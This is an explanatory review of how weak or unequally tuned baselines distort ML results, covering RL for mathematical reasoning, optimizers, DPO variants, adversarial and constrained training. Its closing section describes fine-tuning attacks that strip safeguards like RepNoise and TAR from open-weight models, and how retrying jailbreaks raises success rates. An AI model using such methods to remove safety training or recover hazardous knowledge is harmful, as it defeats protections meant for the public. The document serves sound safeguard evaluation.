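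Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions produced the largest gains. OpenThinker scored 30.5% on AIME'24, compared with 12.3% for the model it started from, and its lead was slightly larger on AIME'25. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning is the more mature approach. These gains look real, but OpenThinker's worked solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. R1-Distill had also been through supervised fine-tuning before anyone applied reinforcement learning to it. The results therefore support training on good solutions, but they don't show that supervised fine-tuning is a better algorithm than reinforcement learning.

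### The same number of attempts

Re-scoring can raise a result as well as lower it. Of the 14 published scores that Tu and colleagues list, eight were higher than what they measured and six were lower. Their list contains only trained models, so it can't show how much each gain over the untreated model shrank. They attribute STILL-3's drop partly to its developers averaging over 64 samples, but averaging more samples makes a score steadier without raising its expected value.

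They have a better argument about the number of attempts. Researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers to a question is correct. If a model writes n answers to a question and c of them are correct, the estimate for that question is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose two of ten answers are correct. Then pass@1 is 20%, but pass@5 is 78%. A paper that gives its trained model five attempts and the untreated model one can therefore show a gain of 58 points between two identical models. Tu and colleagues recommend giving both models the same number of attempts and plotting the score against k.

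### Seven papers and their starting scores

In 2025, several widely read papers reported that reinforcement learning improved mathematical reasoning with hardly any valid feedback. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including some of these. It compared each paper's score for the model before training with a reference score for the same model, taken from the developer's own release or from *A Sober Look*, which Prabhu co-wrote. In most cases the paper's starting score was significantly lower than the reference score, and in quite a few the trained model's score was too.

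The first case Chandak and his co-authors discuss is *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues (2025), who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that were random or even favoured wrong answers. A Graphcore Research note on the paper lists the model's starting score on MATH500 as 49.4%, compared with 64.3% in the standardised evaluation. The table applies both starting scores to the gains they quote from the paper.

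| What the training rewarded | Reported gain | Resulting score | Lead over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 points | 78.2% | 13.9 points |
| The model's own majority answer | 26.5 points | 75.9% | 11.6 points |
| Wrong answers | 24.6 points | 74.0% | 9.7 points |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 points | 70.8% | 6.5 points |
| Correct format only | 16.4 points | 65.8% | 1.5 points |

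With the higher starting score, the gain from random rewards falls from about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards to about half. The 7.4-point difference between the two trained models stays the same, because a low baseline raises every gain by the same number of points.

However, the last column mixes two test setups. A reader of the post objected that a better setup might also add 15 points to the trained model's score, in which case the original gain would be real. The proper check would be to score both models in the same setup. The post's authors agreed that this would be ideal but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. The reader suggested that the papers therefore provide too little evidence for their conclusions, a weaker claim than that the conclusions are false, and the post's authors accepted this summary.

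If a trained model scores below the original model's published score, the paper has not shown that training achieves more than a better prompt would, though the trained model might also improve with that prompt. If it scores above the published score, as the model trained with random rewards does here, some gain remains after the correction, provided that the two tests are otherwise comparable. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that some of the published scores come from prompts with worked examples, which the papers' own tests did not use. They argue that training should beat worked examples anyway, because adding them takes no effort.

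The Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that the original results hold across several prompts. The post also shows how hard it is to define a fully tuned baseline. When the team put meaningless placeholder text in front of each question, the untreated model scored 19.4 points higher on MATH500 than with Qwen's default prompt. The placeholder text also outperformed the prompt from *A Sober Look*. The post links to a set of models, so other researchers may now be able to run the check that the reader asked for.

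The two sides have since come to agree more. According to the abstract of *Spurious Rewards*, which Shao and colleagues revised in February 2026, such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability. In a summary of the paper for ICML 2026, the gains are attributed to a bias in GRPO that can amplify the model's existing habits, such as writing solutions in the style of Python code without running any. This explanation fits Chandak and colleagues' view that much of the gain was available without training.

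### When random rewards help

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) examines when such surprising results hold. The researchers hypothesized that weak or random rewards help only if the model is already good at the task, as measured by pass@k. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on mathematics and logic problems with several kinds of reward. The table shows some of the accuracies. SynLogic is a set of logic puzzles, and Operation is a set of problems with newly defined rules.

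| Reward | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, Operation | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 40.8% | 27.2% | 1.5% | 32.5% |
| Correct answers | 71.0% | 82.4% | 42.6% | 38.6% |
| Random | 57.5% | 53.6% | 10.2% | 26.8% |
| Wrong answers | 57.0% | 60.8% | 0.0% | 26.4% |
| Correct format only | 55.3% | 37.2% | 1.5% | 31.5% |

Rewarding correct answers helped in all four columns. Random rewards helped Qwen considerably on MATH500 and Operation, where its pass@k was high, but made Llama worse at mathematics. They also raised Qwen's score on SynLogic by nearly nine points, which doesn't fit the hypothesis well.

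Some researchers attribute Qwen's odd results to test questions in its pretraining data. When Tu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each question, it still gave the right final answer to 58% of the MATH500 questions, but to none from AIME'25. Wu and colleagues also found signs of contamination on MATH500. But memorised questions can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards also worked on Operation, where Wu and colleagues found no signs of contamination.

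Their study has a baseline problem of its own. They score the untreated Qwen2.5-7B at 40.8% on MATH500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues score it at 64.6%. Against the higher figure, the gain from correct rewards would be about 6 points instead of 30, and the models trained with random or wrong rewards would be worse than the untreated one. The low pass@1 may even partly explain why random or wrong rewards appeared to help. A model with a high pass@k and a low pass@1 can often solve a problem but doesn't do so reliably, so a better prompt or almost any training that makes its answers more consistent could raise its score.

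The format-only reward gave Qwen 14.5 of the 30 points on MATH500 but nothing on SynLogic, where correct rewards added 41. Poor answer format is therefore unlikely to explain the SynLogic gain, so the gain is good evidence that reinforcement learning with correct rewards can teach a model something it couldn't do before.

### Optimizers against a tuned AdamW

A baseline can be poorly tuned even after years of use. AdamW, a variant of Adam, has long been the standard optimizer for pretraining language models. Developers of newer optimizers often report speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over it. A speedup of 2 means that the model reaches the same prediction error with half the training text. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*.

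Several developers of new optimizers had used a recipe for AdamW from the GPT-3 paper as their baseline. Tuning only the recipe's learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer that was twice as fast as the untuned recipe would be no faster than tuned AdamW.

Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives. For each of six combinations of model size and amount of data, they varied one setting at a time, kept the best value, and repeated this until nothing improved. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW. The best group, which adjusts whole matrices of weights together, was about 1.3 times as fast on models below 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

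They also found that giving every optimizer the same settings is unfair. Weight decay, which keeps the weights small, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer. A team that fixes it at 0.1 for both under-tunes Lion, although its paper can truthfully report identical settings.

The decline at larger sizes may itself come from tuning. Wen and colleagues extrapolated their settings for 1.2 billion parameters from smaller models instead of repeating the full search. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that matrix-based optimizers stay about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters if researchers adjust the settings correctly for model size, and that the advantage quickly disappears if they don't. The studies differ in other ways, so this doesn't settle the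 disagreement, but it shows that poor tuning can hide a new method's advantage as well as create one.

### The argument for equal tuning

The case for giving a baseline the same tuning as a new method can be set out in four steps.

1. A paper that says one method is better than another makes a claim about the methods, not about how hard its authors worked on each.
2. A method's score depends both on the method and on the search that found its settings.
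3. If the searches were unequal, a gap can appear between equally good methods, or disappear between unequal ones.
4. Readers can't subtract the effect of the search unless someone has measured it.

A gap therefore supports the claim only if both methods had comparable searches, or if the search favoured the method that lost.

An opponent can accept all four steps and still object that equal effort is the wrong rule. An established baseline already benefits from years of other people's tuning, while a new method starts with none. If each now gets 20 trials, the baseline has still had far more in total, so on this view, extra trials for the new method only make up for that difference.

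This objection is sound if the inherited settings suit the new conditions, but they often don't. Rainbow's original settings suited runs 500 times as long as those in the SimPLe comparison, and AdamW could inherit a poor learning rate because successive papers copied it. A team can check by running a small search around the inherited settings. The study of deleting weights did this for ordinary fine-tuning, and its result did not change. If the baseline improves, the team should report the better score, even if others have long used the old settings.

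The objection is stronger as a warning against rejecting new methods too early. If the matrix-based optimizers lose their advantage because of poor settings, a small equal budget could make a good method look useless. But a developer who adopts a method also has to tune it, so equal budgets are a fair test of what the developer would gain at that budget. Finding out which method is better in principle may require much larger searches for both.

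*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers. The researchers did 27 tuning runs for the fine-tuning baseline but used a single published recipe, with small changes, for GRPO. A poorly tuned baseline therefore can't explain a win for GRPO, but if GRPO loses, the reason may be too little tuning, although the published recipe already reflects some earlier tuning.

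*The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) trains ordinary GRPO with the same learning rate, other training settings, and number of sampled answers as the new method. It gives each of the other baselines three tuning runs and uses separate validation questions to choose which run to report. This setup matches compute well across methods, but the results for Lion and AdamW show that it is risky to assume two similar methods have the same best learning rate.

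*DataFlex-RL* (2026) uses one GRPO recipe to test eight methods for selecting or reweighting training questions. None clearly did better than GRPO with randomly chosen questions, which improved a Qwen model by 7.76 points. The researchers say this doesn't prove the methods equivalent, and that longer training or other hyperparameters might still produce gains. A shared recipe stops a team from favouring its own method, but it puts any method that needs different settings at a disadvantage.

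## Preference, adversarial and constrained training compared again

Researchers have also repeated comparisons of methods for preference training of language models, adversarial training of image classifiers, and reinforcement learning that keeps a measure of harm below a limit. In each area, some reported advances shrank or disappeared when other researchers tuned the competing methods or changed the tasks.

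### DPO and its variants

DPO, the common version of preference training, compares the model with its own starting point. Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y) the probability under the model it started from. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, DPO calculates the gap

g = log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))

and minimises −log σ(β·g), where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The gap grows as training makes a more likely and b less likely than they were at the start. With a large β, even a small gap brings the loss close to zero, so the model stays closer to its starting behaviour.

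Researchers have proposed many variants of this loss. The table describes four of them.

| Variant | Change from DPO |
|---|---|
| IPO | Aims for a fixed gap of 1/(2β) instead of favouring ever larger ones |
| SimPO | Drops the starting model, averages over the length of each answer, and requires the preferred answer to lead by a margin γ |
| ORPO | Combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage, and uses the odds of an answer instead of π/π₀ |
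| ASFT | Resembles ORPO, but scores each answer separately instead of comparing the two |

New variants still appear often, usually with reported gains over older ones. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent improvements over existing methods, and *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial ones.

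### Eight methods from the same starting point

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with seven other methods in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. In their main experiments, every method started from the same supervised model and trained on the same answer pairs. They tested each method with at least six values of β and four learning rates, for a total of at least 24 settings. ORPO and ASFT originally had no β, so the researchers added one.

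The researchers first measured how much a separate supervised stage matters, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They used AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges whether each answer beats a reference model's. The original one-stage ORPO won 14.8% of the time, against 23.4% for DPO. After a separate supervised stage, ORPO won 24.1%. DPO's 8.6-point lead therefore came from the supervised stage, and ORPO's 0.7-point lead with that stage added is smaller than the standard error of either score. The researchers had searched 24 settings for the one-stage form too, so too little tuning does not explain its weak result.

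Tuning β mattered just as much for some methods. In Reddit post summarisation, it raised ORPO's win rate by 7 points and ASFT's by 43. With tuned settings, seven of the eight methods scored between 90.2% and 92.6%, and ASFT scored 87.2%. A score based on 500 summaries has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the differences among the top seven are too small to rank them reliably.

Some differences remained on harder tasks. The next table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's results on ArenaHard, another benchmark in which a language model compares answers. The supervised model scored 2.6% before preference training. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, while a pointwise loss raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score separately.

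| Method | Type of loss | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5% |

The confidence intervals extend 1.5 to 2 points to either side, so the four pairwise methods are hard to tell apart. The pairwise and pointwise groups differ more clearly. Of the 70 ways to assign the eight methods to two groups of four, this split gave the largest difference on every measure, which would happen by chance about 1.4% of the time. This alone is modest evidence, because the researchers could have grouped the methods in other ways. But the result recurred on Mistral 7B, where every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on all three measures.

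The difference between the groups was unclear for a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity to raise or lower all answers to a request together, which doesn't improve their order. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones neither kind of loss achieves much, so this would hurt results only on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

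The researchers apparently chose each method's best settings on the same benchmarks they report, so the scores are probably somewhat inflated. For AlpacaEval 2, the inflation is below two points according to the formula for equally good settings. It should affect all eight methods about equally, because their searches were similar. A single lucky setting is also unlikely to explain the difference between pairwise and pointwise methods. When the researchers averaged each method's three best settings on the 8-billion-parameter model, every pairwise method still beat every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2.

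Preference training therefore held up easily when re-tested, and so did the advantage of pairwise losses at intermediate difficulty. The choice between the ratio π/π₀ and the odds made no consistent difference. These experiments measured the quality of ordinary answers, so they don't show whether the methods would rank the same way at refusing harmful requests.

### How much the settings alone can do

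A badly chosen setting can more than erase the benefit of preference training with DPO. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of learning rate and β. They rated the results on the Elo scale, which converts rating gaps into expected win rates. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best of 16 combinations rated about 295 points above the worst, an expected win rate of 84.5%. DPO's gain over the supervised model was only 176 points, or a 73% win rate, and the worst combinations rated below the supervised model.

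A new variant can beat a baseline simply because the baseline was badly tuned. Liao and colleagues tested DPO on Mistral 7B at several values of β. Only β = 0.01 did fairly well, and some other values left the model worse than before preference training. Fan and colleagues varied SimPO's margin γ on answer pairs of similar quality. The model won 3.2% of comparisons at γ = 6 and 49.5% at γ = 1. On pairs that differed more in quality, where they used a larger β, the same change in γ changed the win rate by little more than one point. A team that ran its SimPO baseline with a γ taken from the wrong kind of dataset could beat it by 40 points without having a better method.

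Giving both methods identical settings doesn't solve this problem, as the comparison of Lion with AdamW showed. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO with a variant called HyPO at one learning rate and one β, both taken from an earlier model's DPO recipe, and describes this as a fair one-to-one comparison. The comparison isolates the effect of the new loss at those settings, but Mahadik and colleagues found that good DPO settings do not transfer reliably between model sizes or training datasets.

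A team also has to decide which score to tune for. In the 4-billion-parameter experiments, the best learning rate for chat benchmarks was 4×10⁻⁷, and the best for tests with fixed answers was five times as high. Tuning for the training loss on held-out pairs worked badly. Choosing the configuration with the lowest loss gave an average result of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is the best available configuration and 1 is the worst. For the smallest model, the configuration with the lowest loss was the worst one. Liao and colleagues similarly found that settings with nearly identical validation results had sharply different chat scores.

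Thorough tuning takes a lot of compute. Mahadik and colleagues used almost 12,000 hours on H100 processors for all their training and testing. They also found that the ranking of settings after 20% to 30% of training was already a useful guide to the final ranking, so a team could save compute by dropping most of a baseline's bad settings early.

Their study compares search procedures at matched budgets but uses only the standard DPO loss, so it cannot rank the variants. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) offers limited evidence from preliminary experiments on two product-review writing tasks, where IPO, ORPO and two other variants did not consistently beat DPO and in several cases did noticeably worse.

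### PPO against DPO

DPO became popular partly because it avoids reinforcement learning. With PPO, developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and this model then scores the language model's answers during reinforcement learning. PPO takes more compute and has many more implementation details than DPO, so researchers can easily produce a weak PPO baseline by accident.

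In the tests Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, carefully tuned PPO outperformed DPO. They attributed much of PPO's performance to large training batches, normalised advantages and a reference model that changes slowly during training. DPO's apparent superiority in earlier comparisons could therefore have come from poor PPO implementations.

As PPO's clipping did in robot control, the result raises the question of whether the details belong to the method. Advantage normalisation can only belong to PPO, because DPO has no advantages to normalise, but larger batches could help DPO too. PPO also learns from answers generated by the current model, while standard DPO uses a fixed collection of answers, so a win for PPO may partly reflect fresher data. Gorbatovski and colleagues limit their conclusions to fixed collections for this reason.

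### Adversarial training of image classifiers

An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing the pixels so slightly that a person would not notice. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by training on such altered images. Let x be an image, y its correct label and δ a change no larger than a limit ε. The training solves

minimise over the weights: the average of max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y)

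In each step of adversarial training, the program searches for the change to an image that most increases the classifier's error, then updates the weights to reduce the error on the changed image. Researchers measure success by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Developers of tamper-resistant safeguards for language models also train against a simulated attacker.

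By 2020, researchers had published many refinements of this procedure. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that simply stopping training early could match the gains of virtually all the recent ones, because it avoids a loss of accuracy caused by overfitting. Long training usually doesn't reduce accuracy on new images in ordinary deep learning, but in adversarial training the classifier overfits to its training images and its robust accuracy on new ones drops greatly. They saw this overfitting on several image collections, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for two ways of measuring the size of an adversarial change to an image. They also tried other remedies for overfitting, such as data augmentation, but none alone clearly improved on early stopping.

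Researchers can easily overlook the choice of when to stop training because it looks like routine practice rather than part of the algorithm. A team that keeps the best checkpoint only for its new method would repeat the mistake made in the published comparison of CURL with DER.

Other routine choices also had large effects. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found that basic settings such as weight decay and the training schedule differed widely across the implementations of dozens of methods. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points, probably enough to cancel the improvement from a new method.

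CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so inflation from selecting the best result could explain little of a 7-point gap. The gap would probably appear again in a rerun, and identifying its cause would require a baseline trained with the same stopping rule and weight decay.

Adversarial training held up as a way to make classifiers more robust. Pang and colleagues re-implemented earlier defences that poor settings had held back. They used a consistent set of good settings and reached new best results, so some of the older refinements may have been better than their published scores suggested.

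### Reinforcement learning with a cost limit

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its expected reward, J, while keeping a separate expected cost, C, at or below a limit, d. A simulated robot might earn reward for reaching a goal and incur cost whenever it touches a hazard.

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty. The agent maximises J − λ(C − d), and the program adjusts the multiplier λ during training:

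λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

The penalty λ grows while the cost is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. It tends to overshoot because it is still high from earlier violations when the cost reaches the limit, which makes the agent too cautious. The penalty then falls until the agent starts breaking the limit again.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed a solution from control engineering. Their PID controller calculates

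λ = max(0, K_P·E + K_I·T + K_D·R)

where E is the current excess C − d, T its running total and R the latest rise in cost. The current excess makes the penalty respond faster, and the latest rise lets it increase before the cost reaches the limit. With K_P and K_D at zero, the formula reduces to the plain Lagrangian method.

They tested the controller on Safety Gym, where simulated robots move between goals while avoiding hazards. On one of its harder tasks, adding the K_P term gave combinations of high final reward and low total violations that the plain method did not reach, which they reported as a new state of the art. The comparison was fairer than many because they ran both methods over the same wide range of K_I. Each setting had only four runs, enough to detect only large differences, but violations improved over much of the range and in all four environments they tested. They tuned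 the controller by hand.

PID control includes the plain method as a special case, so a complete search over its three settings is very unlikely to end with a worse result. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a more elaborate controller whose form includes both methods. In practice, the extra settings are worthwhile only if they improve results enough to justify the extra trials.

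### The same controller on other tasks

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, used the PID method as a baseline for their own approach, which shows the agent how much of its cost limit remains. They reported no significant difference between PID and the plain Lagrangian, even after what they call significant tuning efforts. The table gives results from training on two of their tasks. Higher task scores are better, and the last column shows the cost that only 1% of attempts exceeded.

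| Task and method | Task score | Average cost | Cost exceeded by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, limit 10, plain | −61.15 | 6.44 | 14.85 |
| Reacher, limit 10, PID | −61.17 | 5.68 | 10.94 |
| Point Goal, limit 20, plain | 2.96 | 19.21 | 55.05 |
| Point Goal, limit 20, PID | 2.90 | 18.24 | 59.78 |

This does not directly contradict the earlier result, because the tasks differed. In the original Safety Gym tasks, each attempt lasts 1,000 steps, hazards appear in new places each time, and the robot gets a new goal whenever it reaches one. Sootla and colleagues used a version with fixed hazards that ends at the first goal. They also used pendulum and robot arm tasks with costs they defined themselves. If the plain method oscillates less on such tasks, PID has less to correct. They did see some improvement in training stability, and on Reacher the highest costs were about a quarter lower with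 PID, although no Lagrangian method converged on that task.

Their tuning is also hard to judge. The paper does not give the number of trials for the PID controller. For other comparisons, it describes tuning the plain Lagrangian on the double pendulum and Reacher, but on the Safety Gym tasks only the new method was tuned, and the baselines kept their default settings. Some final values, such as a penalty learning rate of 0.03, are not among those listed as tried, so the search apparently went beyond the published one.

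In a later, larger comparison, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) did 2,480 training runs on eight tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an expanded successor to Safety Gym. They tested each update rule at two cost limits per task, with ten seeds each. The table shows average results for some of these cases.

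| Task and cost limit | Plain: reward | Plain: cost | PID: reward | PID: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 10 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 22.3 | 27.5 |
| Button, 10 | 0.5 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 15.6 |
| Button, 25 | 5.6 | 26.7 | 5.4 | 24.9 |
| Circle, 25 | 41.8 | 19.9 | 46.1 | 23.4 |
| Ant, 25 | 3,387 | 27.8 | 3,332 | 18.6 |

On the Goal task, PID earned more than three times the reward, but its cost was nearly three times the limit, so whether a paper recommended PID there would depend on whether it emphasised reward or enforced the limit. The Button results reverse when the limit changes, since only the plain method met a cost limit of 10 and only PID met a limit of 25. Across all 16 combinations of task and limit, the plain method's average cost met the limit in 12 and PID's in 9. Several of these results depend on less than one point of cost, well within the variation between seeds. Spoor and colleagues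 conclude that no update rule is consistently best and recommend testing at several cost limits.

The comparison by Spoor and colleagues is a weak test of the PID idea. They used one controller setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and K_D at zero. When K_P equals K_I, the proportional term does little more than count the latest violation twice, so their controller was close to the plain method with a different step size. In Stooke and colleagues' example of PID damping oscillations, K_P was 100 times K_I. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that testing more settings would be more informative, but describe theirs as the most common choice in practice.

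These studies support only the claim that a well-chosen PID controller can reduce violations during training on tasks where the plain method oscillates. They don't show that it generally produces a better final agent, and a developer who installs it with common settings may get no benefit.

### Violations during tuning

In constrained reinforcement learning, searching for good settings can itself cause harm. An agent learns by acting, so a robot that trains in a real workshop may damage equipment or injure someone before it behaves safely. Testing each new setting repeats this dangerous period.

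Stooke and colleagues measured part of this cost by adding up the violations over a training run:

V = Σ max(0, Cₜ − d)

where Cₜ is the average cost per attempt at update t. This is more informative than the final cost alone, since two agents that end up equally safe may have caused very different amounts of harm while learning. But V covers one run. If a team does k runs to find its settings, the total is V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₖ, and a paper that reports only the winning run leaves out all the other terms.

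Suppose method A causes 20 collisions in a training run at its best settings, but a team needs 30 runs to find those settings. Method B causes 100 collisions and works at its default settings. If we compare only the final runs, A looks five times as safe. But even if A's other 29 runs went as well as its best one, A caused 600 collisions in total, compared with 100 for B. A's true total is probably higher, because the settings a team rejects are often the ones that caused the most collisions.

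Even a run with V = 0 can involve many accidents, because the limit allows some cost in every attempt. In one experiment by Stooke and colleagues, a four-legged robot trained for 40,000 attempts of 1,000 steps each, with a cost limit of 200 per attempt. It could have accumulated 8 million units of cost without exceeding the limit.

None of this harmed anyone, because the robots were simulated. Ji and colleagues note that safety concerns are minimal in simulation, where most such training takes place, but expect more agents to train directly in the real world as tasks become too complex to simulate well. Sootla and colleagues aim to keep every attempt within the limit once training is complete, and say their approach does not address violations during training.

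A team can reduce the harm by tuning in a simulator and doing only the final run on the real robot. This works only if the best settings are similar in both places. Spoor and colleagues found that the best fixed value of λ varied considerably between simulated tasks and depended on the cost limit. A value that suits the simulator may therefore need further adjustment on the robot, where every extra run can cause real violations.

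## Safeguard tests whose verdict changes on a rerun

In the comparisons so far, a team could make its method look better by tuning it well and its rival badly. A team that claims its safeguard withstands attack has an incentive to put little effort into the attack, because it attacks its own model and reports how little damage the attack did. A poor learning rate, too few runs or a bug in the attack code will all make the safeguard look stronger.

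A developer who trains a model once will get a fairly typical result, so the average across runs is a good guide. But an attacker can run the same attack many times, check each result and keep the best. The best run is therefore the relevant measure of what an attacker could achieve, even though picking it would inflate the score in an ordinary comparison.

### One attack with three success rates

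If an attack succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

An attack that succeeds in 30% of runs succeeds at least once in five tries 83% of the time, because 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. *The Great Pretender* (2026) also considers a stricter count, in which an attack succeeds only if every try works. By that standard, the same attack succeeds in five tries 0.2% of the time. A paper could truthfully report 83%, 30% or 0.2%, but 83% is the relevant figure if a single success is enough to cause the harm.

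*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) cautions that this formula may not hold when requests differ in difficulty or when an attack learns from its failures. If an attack always works on 30% of requests and never on the rest, its average success rate is 30%, but retrying won't make it succeed on any more requests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the numbers of tries before the test and reporting the success rate at each, so that a team can't pick a favourable number afterwards.

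A few failed runs of an attack are weak evidence that a safeguard works. If an attack succeeds in 30% of runs, a team that tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail. Five failures in a row are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an attack that succeeds in up to 45% of runs. To bring that upper limit below 5%, the team would need 59 failures in a row.

### Five reruns of two safeguards

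Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can often remove its refusals with a short fine-tuning run. Several teams have proposed safeguards meant to survive this. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested two of them, RepNoise and TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They chose these two because the developers had stated clearly which attacks the safeguards should withstand and what would count as failure.

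RepNoise trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful material resemble random noise. Its developers reported that the protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR (tamper attack resistance) first scrambles a model's representations of weapons knowledge in a similar way, then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Its developers reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 training steps, as measured by WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Guessing on WMDP gives a score of 25%.

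The original RepNoise test used the training examples in a fixed order and had no other source of randomness. When Qi and colleagues repeated the test with the same fixed order, they got the published results. They then ran the same code five times with the data in random order. The published scores lay within the range of these five runs. But in two of the published attack settings, the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

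TAR gave a similar result. The researchers reran three of its developers' own attacks on the model's biology knowledge, five times each. Before any attack, the protected model scored about 25% on the biology questions. The original paper reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. These figures also fell within the range of the reruns, but each attack's highest score was above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

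Lucky guessing can't explain those scores. Even on a test of 100 questions, 60% would be eight standard errors above chance. The best runs recovered the knowledge, and an attacker could keep the resulting model. The developers' numbers were accurate, and anyone who used the original data order would have confirmed them. However, one run per attack was too few to show what an attacker could achieve with several tries.

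### Different code and different prompts

Qi and colleagues also repeated the attacks with a widely used standard training program in place of the developers' own, keeping the model, settings and data the same. The attacks became more reliable, and the model protected by RepNoise was as vulnerable as the unprotected one. As with TRPO, two programs that nominally ran the same algorithm led to different verdicts, and in this case the weaker program made the safeguard look better.

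The score of the first public version of TAR also depended on the test format. It scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, but above 45% without any attack when the test used a different prompt format and a different way of reading off the answers, so the model had kept more of the knowledge than the standard test showed.

After Qi and colleagues finished testing that version, TAR's developers independently released a corrected one. They had found that the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained many biology texts, which had weakened the unlearning. Changing the format no longer raised the score in the corrected version. Qi and colleagues used this version for most of their results, as the developers had asked, so the reruns above 60% apply to it.

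However, the correction made the model worse at answering harmless questions. Qi and colleagues asked both versions 100 biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and the corrected one often produced nonsense. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to another language model. Average perplexity was 3.8 for the unprotected model, 5.0 for the first version and 16.4 for the corrected one.

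Broader tests showed further losses. Higher scores are better in the first four rows of the table. The last two rows give the percentage of harmful requests the model answered, so lower is better.

| Test | Unprotected | TAR, first version | TAR, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
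| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The safeguard lowered the model's MMLU score by about ten points, but that understates the lost ability, because the model also almost stopped solving mathematics problems. The model also became more likely to answer other harmful requests, perhaps because the new training had partly overwritten its earlier refusal training.

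In further experiments, both protected models largely regained their harmful abilities after training on data that could not have taught them those abilities. Qi and colleagues conclude that neither safeguard had removed the information, although the developers of both had described their methods as removal or unlearning.

### An average over 28 attacks

TAR's developers tested 28 attacks, more than most teams do, and their main table gives the average result. But 20 of the 28 were versions of one attack, run on the same dataset with different settings. Only two were of a type that the developers reported had largely broken the safeguard.

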